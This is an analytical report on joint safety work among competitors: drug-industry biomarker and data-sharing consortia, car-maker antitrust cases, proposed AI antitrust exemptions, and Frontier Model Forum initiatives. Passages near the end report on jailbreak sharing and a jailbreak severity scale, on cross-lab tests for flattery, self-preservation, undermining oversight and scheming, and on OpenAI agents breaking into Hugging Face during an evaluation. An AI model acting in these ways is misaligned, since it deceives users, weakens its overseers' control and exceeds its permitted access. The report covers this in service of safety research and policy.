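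When its rivals can freely use any safety test it develops, a drug company may not find the test worth paying for alone, and would rather let the others pay. AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* describes the FDA's biomarker qualification programme as an answer to this kind of market failure, in which nobody is responsible for developing the tests.

### The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium

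In March 2006 the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit organisation in Arizona that the FDA had helped found, announced a consortium to work on the problem. The first members included Bristol-Myers Squibb, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Novartis, Pfizer, Roche and Schering-Plough. They agreed to share the laboratory tests they had developed and try out one another's methods. C-Path would summarise the results for the FDA, which advised the consortium without joining it (Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006)).

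The legal agreement let companies patent methods they developed together but required them to give the other members access, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* (2006). Outsiders had no such guarantee, which gave companies a reason to join even though the FDA's acceptance of a method would apply to everyone. Members pay a fee and contribute laboratory work, and an FDA grant covers part of the cost. By 2015 the consortium had 18 corporate members, according to *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (Sauer, Walker and Porter, 2015).

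The first project looked for substances in urine whose levels would show kidney damage early. Merck and Novartis had found and tested most of the evidence before sharing it with the others. The members considered 22 candidates and submitted seven. The table shows what each laboratory contributed.

| | Novartis | Merck | FDA's own laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies in rats | 19 | 20 | 4 |
| Compounds that damage the kidney | 8 | 11 | 4 |
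| Compounds that don't | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| New markers measured | KIM-1, clusterin, total protein, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin | KIM-1, albumin, trefoil factor-3 | KIM-1 |

The companies did much less cross-testing than they had planned. The only new marker that all three laboratories measured was a protein called KIM-1, and they had only two kidney-damaging drugs in common. The other six markers each relied on one company's measurements. *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009), a review of the submission for the FDA, lists this among its weaknesses. Pathologists at Merck and Novartis did agree on a common vocabulary and scale for grading kidney damage, without which nobody could have compared the two companies' results.

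The new markers still did better than the old tests. The reviewers scored each test by how often it gave a higher reading for an injured rat than an uninjured one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In Novartis's rats with damaged kidney tubules, creatinine scored 0.72, urea nitrogen 0.75 and KIM-1 0.89. For damage to the kidney's filters, creatinine scored 0.55 and the best new marker, cystatin C, scored 0.90.

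C-Path submitted the data to the American and European regulators together on 15 June 2007, 15 months after the launch. The regulators asked for more, and the consortium sent further data until January 2008. According to Woosley's *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements* (2010), both agencies accepted the seven markers on 7 April 2008. Japan's regulator accepted them in 2010.

The regulators accepted the markers for a narrow purpose, voluntary use in rat studies alongside the standard tests. The European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009) lists the gaps in evidence that kept the agency from endorsing them for general monitoring of patients. The companies had often collected the data after the fact, had examined a single slice of one kidney from each rat, and hadn't shown that the markers follow an injury as it worsens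 or heals.

### Ten more years to a test for people

Progress then slowed. Sauer and colleagues, who all worked at C-Path, say this was because regulators kept changing their view of how much evidence they needed and companies held back data. Some companies feared losing a competitive advantage, and some feared that evidence of harm would be used against them in lawsuits. The disclosure contracts discussed earlier could pay a company for its know-how, but they wouldn't protect it from patients' lawsuits.

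In 2014 the FDA and the European agency began issuing letters of support, which encourage companies to use a promising marker before the evidence is complete. The consortium received the first of these letters. It also joined a $4 million project with the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health to study kidney markers in patients. In 2018, 12 years after the consortium began, the FDA accepted a panel of six urine markers for early human trials, its first acceptance of a safety marker for use in people.

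The qualification programme as a whole has been slow. *Data-Driven Insights*, an analysis by the patient advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, counts only eight markers accepted between 2007 and July 2025, and one more since. It presumably counts a panel as one marker, because the first submission alone contained seven. The group found that the programme had worked somewhat better for safety markers than for others.

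Companies do use the results. C-Path (2026) announced a paper which found that the number of registered clinical trials specifying the six kidney markers as safety measures has risen since 2018. The paper also describes cases in which the markers helped companies choose a dose or decide whether to continue. But its five authors work for C-Path and two member companies, Genentech and Merck, and the increase doesn't show how many trials would have used the markers without the consortium.

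Nobody seems to have compared consortium members with non-members on safety spending, drug failures or harm to patients. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret, because any company may use an accepted marker, so members and non-members could look the same even if the consortium succeeded.

The Health and Environmental Sciences Institute, a consortium, ran joint studies on whether laboratory and animal tests predict which drugs will cause a dangerous heart rhythm, and regulators drew on the results for an international guideline. According to *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, this work has benefited patients, as approved drugs have since almost stopped causing unexpected cases. But the institute is judging its own work, and companies may have changed their testing for other reasons.

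### Old records in neutral hands

Drug companies also have decades of animal studies in their archives, many on drugs that failed. Other companies could use the results to avoid similar compounds, but few of the studies have been published, and even the company that owns a study may struggle to retrieve it, according to *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*. In 2010 the European Union and the drug industry's European federation started the eTOX project to combine the archives in one database, with a budget of €18.7 million over seven years.

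The companies would not simply hand their files to each other. A failed compound may have close relatives still in development, so its chemical structure can reveal what a company is working on. They gave the data to Lhasa Limited, a British charity that had already handled shared data for the industry, and called it the "honest broker". Briggs, Barber and colleagues (2014), in *Value of shared preclinical safety studies*, describe how companies sorted their data by sensitivity:

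- All project members could see the data that a company classed as non-confidential.
- Only Lhasa and the owner could see confidential data, and a researcher who wanted to build a model from them had to sign a secrecy agreement with the owner.
- Some data never left the company, which could still use them to check the project's models.

By 2014, 13 companies had contributed data from 3,970 reports, and the shared database covered 1,214 compounds. For 477 of these, the companies shared the test results but hid the chemical structure. Scientists can still use those records to study which blood test results are associated with liver damage, but they can't use a new molecule's similarity to these compounds to predict whether it will be toxic. Companies and pathologists had used different words for the same findings, so staff had to match the terms by hand. By then, they had matched 98% of the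 terms for organs but only 67% of those for tissue damage.

Several companies were already using the database to compare new drugs with old ones. This shows that members found it useful, but not how many failures or animal tests it prevented. The companies also kept sharing data after eTOX through its successor, eTRANSAFE, which gathered more than 10,000 studies from 13 companies on a platform for project members (GRIB's *Culmination of the eTRANSAFE project*).

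A third project, VICT3R, began in September 2024 with 37 organisations, 23 of them from industry. It reuses data on control animals. These animals received no drug, so their data reveal little about a company's products. About a quarter of the animals in safety studies are controls, according to the Innovative Health Initiative, the European partnership that funds the project. Companies could use fewer animals if old records replaced these controls and regulators accepted the method. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists regulatory acceptance among VICT3R's aims.

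### Genetic data for everyone

The International Serious Adverse Event Consortium studied why a few patients react severely to drugs that most people tolerate. If one patient in 10,000 has such a reaction, a company that has treated 100,000 people can expect about ten cases, too few for most genetic studies. Ten such companies together could find about 100.

This non-profit consortium looked for genetic variants that would identify patients at risk. According to *Shared Genetic Risk Factors Across Carbamazepine‐Induced Hypersensitivity Reactions*, a study it supported on an epilepsy drug, the consortium's funders included the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, and nine drug companies, among them Merck, Novartis and Pfizer. The consortium released its data publicly, whereas eTOX kept its database for members. The difference makes sense, because a patient's genes reveal nothing about a company's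 unfinished drugs, and a warning about a variant helps patients only if their doctors know of it. Public release also removes any advantage of membership, so companies had to value the findings enough to pay for research that everyone could use. As with the other consortia, no comparison with companies outside it is available.

### Which of these conditions AI developers have

The drug companies limited their cooperation to sharing tests, vocabularies and records, and kept competing over the drugs themselves. AI developers could similarly share safety tests but not training methods, as suggested earlier.

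AI developers could also find a neutral host for joint safety research. They already exchange some safety information through an industry body, but if it depends on its members for money, it may find it hard to publish results that embarrass them. C-Path, by contrast, now gets 56% of its funding from the American government. A host like Lhasa could hold one developer's dangerous test questions and run them on another's model, so that neither saw the other's secrets. Protecting developers from lawsuits would be harder, since a record that a model behaved dangerously could be evidence against its maker.

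AI developers mostly lack the incentive that regulation gives drug companies to develop safety tests together. An American company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a test that the FDA accepts is valuable to every drug company. No American agency has to approve an AI model before its release. Outside auditors, or the compulsory insurer that Trout proposes, might create some of the same demand by accepting results only from tests they trust.

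A reward of this kind can also speed up development. The FDA promoted the consortium partly as a way to get drugs to patients faster, which is a benefit if the drugs are safe. An AI developer that satisfied an auditor sooner might use the saved time to build a more capable model, as in Gan's calculations.

Drug companies' old data stays useful because rats' kidneys respond to a toxic drug much as they did 20 years ago. This may be the hardest condition for AI developers to reproduce. They have plenty of test results on models they no longer sell, and sharing them would give away little, but a new model may behave quite differently from one that is two years old. Developers would probably have to share results from their current models, which they have most reason to keep secret.

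## Legal cases on cooperation over protective technology

Competition authorities have twice acted against car makers for how they cooperated on equipment that made cars less harmful. Both times, the companies began with joint technical work that was lawful or looked harmless. The authorities objected to what the companies then agreed not to do.

### American car makers and smog, 1953 to 1969

In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced much of Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust. Car makers responded by researching pollution jointly through the Automobile Manufacturers Association. In 1955 they signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each company use the others' patents on pollution-control devices for free.

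In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing or installing pollution control devices for cars. According to the complaint, they agreed to install a device only on a date they had all accepted, to limit publicity about their own research, and to jointly appraise any patent that an outside inventor offered to one of them.

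In its complaint, the government gave examples of delay. It said the companies could have fitted 1962 models nationwide with a valve that sends leaking gases from the crankcase back into the engine, and that some were willing to, but that they agreed to wait for the 1963 models. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California officials that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. A 1960 California law made exhaust controls compulsory once the state had certified two that worked. In June 1964 the state certified four, all from outside suppliers, and the car makers then fitted their own systems to 1966 models.

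The California law may explain why car makers would need an agreement to hold back, even though drivers gain little from cleaning their own exhaust. A company that proved a device worked would help the state to require it of everyone. Suppose the first company to fit a device gains 40 in goodwill and sales after paying for it, while its rival loses 15. The law then makes both fit it, which costs each of them another 30. The first company ends up with 10 and its rival with −45. Each would like to move first but fears that the other will, so both are better off agreeing to wait, which leaves the public breathing dirtier air.

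In October 1969 the court entered a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree barred the companies from agreeing to delay or restrict the devices, and from exchanging confidential information about applied research on them, though not about basic research. They could not file joint statements with regulators about emission rules without the regulator's permission. They also had to end the 1955 agreement and license its patents to anyone free of charge.

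The companies admitted nothing, and no court decided whether the delays had happened as alleged. Slow progress alone wouldn't prove a conspiracy. Free cross-licensing with separate research budgets is an information-sharing venture, and the Kamien, Muller and Zang model predicts that members of such a venture will do less research even if nobody agrees to delay anything. The common installation dates were stronger evidence for the government, because sharing patents doesn't require them.

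### German car makers and diesel exhaust, 2009 to 2014

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Car makers can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. The car carries the fluid in a separate tank, and cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more fluid.

Suppose a car needs 1 litre of exhaust-cleaning fluid per 1,000 km to meet the legal limit and goes 15,000 km between services. A 15-litre tank will last until the next service. If the maker wants cleaner exhaust and raises the dose to 1.5 litres per 1,000 km, either the car needs a 22.5-litre tank, which takes up more space and adds weight, or the driver must refill the 15-litre tank after 10,000 km. Companies that agree on the same tank size and range have therefore largely decided how clean their cars will be.

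In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche) had colluded to limit competition over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Their engineers met regularly to discuss the cleaning system, which uses a fluid stored in a separate tank. Between June 2009 and October 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and ranges, reached a common understanding of the average car's fluid consumption, and exchanged sensitive commercial information. Each could then be confident that the others would not compete by cleaning better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it.

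| Company | Fine |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen group | €502 million |
| BMW | €373 million |
| Daimler | None, because it reported the cartel (it would have owed about €727 million) |

All the companies accepted the finding in a settlement. The Commission reduced the fines by a further 20% because it had never before condemned a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any agreement on prices or customers. Volkswagen said afterwards that the companies had never put the content of the talks into practice. European law didn't require the Commission to prove otherwise, because the Commission treated the agreement as harmful by its nature. The decision therefore doesn't show how much dirtier the cars were. It is also separate from Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests. The Commission did not find that the companies had coordinated that.

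The Commission also told the companies which of their joint work was lawful. They could standardise the opening through which drivers refill the tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software for dosing it. Unlike agreeing on the range, any of these would help a company that wanted cleaner exhaust as much as one that only wanted to meet the legal limit.

### American guidance on cooperation between competitors

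In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000, which described "safety zones" for ventures unlikely to harm competition. The agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained to the agencies that they had acted in the last weeks of an administration without planning a replacement. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

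AI developers and their lawyers often cite as precedent a 2014 joint statement by the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. The agencies had found that companies were reluctant to tell each other about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The statement said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of this kind. It covers technical information, such as the signature of a piece of malicious software. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate on the pace of AI development or on release dates.

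The statement also described only how the two federal agencies interpreted the law, so customers, rivals and state governments could still sue. Congress addressed this 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which sharing certain threat information does not violate antitrust law.

### Does AI safety need a waiver?

In his September 2026 essay asking for a narrow waiver, Dario Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between AI developers on slowing down, or at least made them possible. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver merely to discuss safety. He and Amodei disagree less than it seems, because discussing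 safety carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a pace of development.

The case for a waiver is strongest for agreements on pace. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a promise not to develop or release products looks like an agreement to restrict output, which courts usually condemn without hearing any justification. Nicholas Felstead, of the Center for Law & AI Risk, adds that a pause works only if developers commit to it, can check on each other and face consequences for cheating. But those features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

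Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to weigh safety against lost competition, as the Supreme Court did when an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding on safety grounds. Felstead thinks courts could be more lenient in AI cases, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction. But a developer's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and possible triple damages before they knew whether a court agreed.

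Fear of antitrust law may also discourage cooperation that is probably legal. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of distillation, in which a company trains its own model on answers from another company's model. American developers say that Chinese companies do this on a large scale, and each developer sees only part of the pattern. The head of the developers' industry body testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article's authors had an interest in the issue, since they had advised the sponsors of the bill it supports and had developed a similar proposal themselves.

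It is hard to measure how much cooperation antitrust law prevents because, as the International Center for Law & Economics points out, the harm lies mostly in projects that companies never start. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. But few companies would want to show a rival an unreleased product even without antitrust law.

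Current and former officials have mostly opposed an exemption. Ferguson said the request sounded like "moat-digging", a way to shield the leading companies from challengers. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, said existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under the previous administration, argued that developers don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit genuine collaboration on safety. PYMNTS reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worry that an exemption could entrench the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

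The American car case best supports their argument. The companies there also had a public purpose, but the progress in California came from a state requirement and from suppliers outside the agreement. If society needs AI developers to slow down, Congress can order them to, and obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Each developer may also slow down alone. The weakness of this argument is that Congress has not yet passed such a law, and a developer that slows down alone may fall behind, as Gan's calculations suggest.

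### The Schiff and Banks bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create two antitrust exemptions. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, before Amodei's essay. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the same proposal in the House.

The first would let developers share information or assistance, including staff and software, to address listed dangers. These include theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with making weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer control. The second would let developers agree to delay or limit the development, release or testing of AI to reduce those dangers. They would have to tell the Justice Department in advance what the danger was and how far the restriction went.

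Developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely for safety. They would also need internal controls to stop staff using shared information for other purposes. The bill excludes price-fixing, dividing markets and exchanging price information from the first exemption only. If an agreement to delay a release also propped up prices, the requirement to act solely for safety would have to rule it out.

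These notices would stay secret, unlike the members' names under the 1984 research act, so customers might not know that an agreement existed. Developers would not have to wait for approval. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement if the developers failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase the listed dangers overall.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The separate bill had not moved beyond its introduction in either chamber by late July, when the House version had five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors, according to *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a legislative tracker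 page from the physics organisation AIP. In mid-November, antitrust specialists were still debating whether Congress should pass any exemption.

### The subscribers' lawsuit and the Justice Department

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, and that they reached this agreement largely on the day the essay appeared, when the heads of the other three publicly endorsed it. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described intense pressure not to slow down alone. They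 argue that subscribers will get less for their money.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. They object to rivals replacing individual responsibility with a private agreement. The companies' best reply is probably that publicly supporting an essay is not an agreement. American courts require more than similar behavior by rivals to find an agreement, and a general wish to slow down doesn't specify who will delay what. A plan with dates and limits would be easier to challenge.

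No court has yet decided the question. SpaceXAI asked to separate its part of the case, in which the plaintiffs say the developers agreed to slow down, and move it to private arbitration. On 27 October the plaintiffs urged the judge to refuse (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, four advocacy groups sued the same companies and Meta in a state court, asking it to stop them from developing or releasing new models (Tom's Guide, *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*). That case concerns public safety under California's unfair competition law, not collusion.

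Antitrust guidance might influence a judge, but it could not have prevented the subscribers from suing. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in September that existing law could accommodate safety work and that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. His department was considering new guidance but had announced none by October, and in November several of the specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's discussion were still asking for it.

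### Felstead's proposals

Felstead suggests four steps, two of which need Congress. Congress could amend the research act, which excludes agreements to restrict output, to cover restrictions tied to a specific danger if they are public, temporary and open to review. It could also pass an exemption modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law, such as the one in the Schiff and Banks bill. Without Congress, the agencies could issue new guidelines that name AI safety research. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review of a proposed plan. The department then says whether it would challenge the plan, but an answer often takes months.

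The legal risk depends heavily on how developers design a pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, a developer stops work on a model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
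|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract with each other | High, and a court might condemn it without considering its purpose |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with one auditor, which tells all of them when to pause | In between, since one company's failed test still stops another's work |
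| Legal requirement | The law orders the pause | None |

A shared auditor could also keep developers' unreleased models secret from each other, as Lhasa did with drug companies' records.

### A test from the two car cases

Both car cases depended on whether a member could still do better than the group. Under the agreements the authorities described, a car maker could not fit a device earlier than the others or clean exhaust more thoroughly without departing from the common plan. A joint safety project passes this test if each member may do more than the agreement requires, do it sooner, and tell customers and regulators about it without breaking a promise to its rivals.

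| Agreement between AI developers | May a member do more, sooner, and say so? |
|---|---|
| Sharing a newly found way of tricking models into dangerous answers | Yes |
| Building a common set of safety tests | Yes |
| Running at least those tests before every release | Yes |
| Paying at least a fixed sum into a joint safety fund | Yes |
| Running only those tests, so that nobody looks safer | No |
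| Introducing a new safeguard on the same date | No |
| Telling regulators together that a safeguard is not yet possible | No |

The test allows a joint budget, which most of the models favour, as long as the budget is a minimum. SEMATECH's dues met this condition because members could spend as much as they liked in their own laboratories. An agreement that passes the test can still be unlawful for other reasons. Felstead's example is an agreement among developers not to undercut each other so that all can afford safety work, which would still be price-fixing.

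The diesel case also shows that companies can limit each other without a written cap. Once each knew the others' planned tank sizes and ranges, it had less reason to build anything better. AI developers should therefore share what they have learned about safety, but not how much safety work they plan to do on their next model beyond any agreed minimum. An independent body could collect those plans if members needed to check on each other.

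An agreement to slow capability development would delay a product that might cause harm, whereas the car makers allegedly delayed equipment that reduced it. A developer could keep to the agreement and still do as much safety work as it wanted, so a slowdown can pass the test and still be an illegal restriction on output. The Schiff and Banks bill would remove that second obstacle for some slowdowns, but its wording also covers agreements to limit "testing, or evaluation". Such limits could be sensible for dangerous experiments, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. But developers could also use the wording to defend an agreement to test less, and a court would then have to decide whether their only purpose was safety.

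## What frontier AI developers have done together

Frontier AI developers do most of their joint safety work through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Outside the Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and groups of developers have signed voluntary pledges with governments. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body to set safety standards. How closely these arrangements resemble the ventures in economic models depends on what the members share, who pays, who may join and what outsiders can check.

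### Membership of the Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum's four founders in May 2024. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named the same six members when he testified to Congress in June 2026. They did not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any European or Chinese developer. Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

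The 2024 criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* require a company to be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company could qualify with a model several months behind the leaders. A member must also publish guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks of frontier models, have a review process that can delay or stop a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years.

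Like SEMATECH's two years' notice, the three-year commitment prevents a company from joining for a few months, learning what it wants and leaving. But the criteria set no minimum for safety research. A member must show that it supports such research, including evaluations by outsiders, and a large developer can do that without spending more than it did before.

### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors set up a fund for safety research by outsiders. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund's size at more than $10 million but doesn't give each donor's share. The philanthropic donors include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor.

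If the founding companies had given the whole $10 million, they would have paid $2.5 million each on average. SEMATECH spent about $200 million a year, or $10 million about every three weeks. The fund is too small to raise or lower total safety effort much, even if every company cut its own safety budget by the amount it gave.

In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum awarded more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The projects included a monitor for AI agents that scheme against their users, tests of whether agents could carry out harmful tasks, and a study of how much AI tools help people with cybersecurity work. The Forum plans to spend what remains of the AI Safety Fund on narrow projects that address urgent problems, so the fund seems to be running down. The number of rejected proposals suggests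 that outside researchers could use more money, though some may have been weak proposals.

Outsiders can see which projects received grants, which is more than they can see of most joint work by developers. But the fund has become less independent of its corporate donors. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, awarded the grants until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, which depends on its members' fees, has managed the money since then.

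### Sharing warnings

By March 2025 all the Forum's members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards)
- threats, such as people trying to steal a model or tamper with it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

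Sharing is voluntary and open only to members. The agreement covers warnings, not safety research in general, so a member that finds a better way to train a safe model can keep it secret.

Members have more reason to share warnings about jailbreaks than about dangerous capabilities. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a warning may prevent an accident that would hurt every developer's reputation, and it reveals little about the sender's research. Telling rivals about a dangerous capability also shows them how far that research has progressed. The agreement lets each company decide what to disclose, and outsiders could not tell if members shared only the warnings that revealed nothing useful to competitors.

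The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It doesn't say how often they shared or whether any company changed a model as a result. The Forum also used its information-sharing agreement to develop test data and guidance on biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, beginning with other frontier developers. In May 2026, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* still called for clearer rules and protections to encourage sharing.

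Some of what the members share protects their business as well as the public. *Frontier Model Forum*, a marketing blog post that cites Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation. They may have shared less than the post suggests, given the testimony, mentioned earlier, that members had been cautious even about discussing detection. Because developers lose customers to distillation, their cooperation against it doesn't show that they would share research that mainly benefits the public.

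### Common terms and a scale for jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports as of September 2026. Many define terms, classify risks and tests, or describe good practice. This work resembles the drug companies' agreement on a common scale for kidney damage.

In November 2026 the Forum proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that a jailbreak gets a score from 0 to 3 on each of four questions:

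- How much does it add to what an attacker could already do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easy is it to use?
- How easy is it to discover?

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the first question matters most. A jailbreak that gets a model to help knock a website offline scores 0 on that question, because criminals can already buy the same service elsewhere. A score of 3 means the jailbroken model is about as useful to an attacker as one with no safeguards. Anthropic had earlier drafted its own severity scale with partners.

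A common scale would make the warnings more useful, since a company could see at once which were urgent. Companies outside the Forum could also use it for free. But the scores depend on what attackers can do without the jailbreak, and that changes as AI improves. A jailbreak that scores 2 in 2026 could score 0 in 2028 because free tools had come to offer attackers the same help. A developer could therefore report that the jailbreaks found in its models had become less severe even if its safeguards were no better than before. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale in the meantime.

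### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because they would have interfered with the tests.

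| | What it tested | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on OpenAI's models | Flattery, help with misuse, self-preservation, undermining oversight | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse; every model except o3 flattered users to some degree |
| OpenAI on Anthropic's models | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, made-up facts, scheming | Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini; on questions meant to prompt made-up facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time |

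A rival makes a good tester because it wants to find faults and has different tests. It could also test its partner leniently in the hope of the same treatment, but OpenAI and Anthropic both published findings that reflected badly on their own products. The results are hard to compare because each company had developed its tests mainly on its own models. OpenAI had also replaced its main models with GPT-5 by the time the reports came out.

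Cross-testing also addresses a problem in economic models of joint ventures, where partners can't see each other's effort. It shows some of what a company's safety spending achieves, though not how much the company spends. To serve as a regular check, it would have to cover each new AI model, preferably before release.

The companies described the exercise as a pilot, and researchers on both sides said they would like to do more. The Forum's list of publications up to September 2026 includes no report of members testing each other's models, but a second round between the two companies wouldn't have to appear there.

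### The planned standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI models before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei's essay of 12 September.

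The three companies had wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft White House order would have created one but did not win enough support within the administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body does not appear to have launched by early December.

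According to 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the AI safety organization planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would support testing by outsiders before release, write rules for reporting accidents, define how developers should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the organization should also run tests itself, which could duplicate the work of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

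The people being considered for its leadership included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, Arati Prabhakar, who advised the Biden administration, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The companies had not yet approached some of the candidates.

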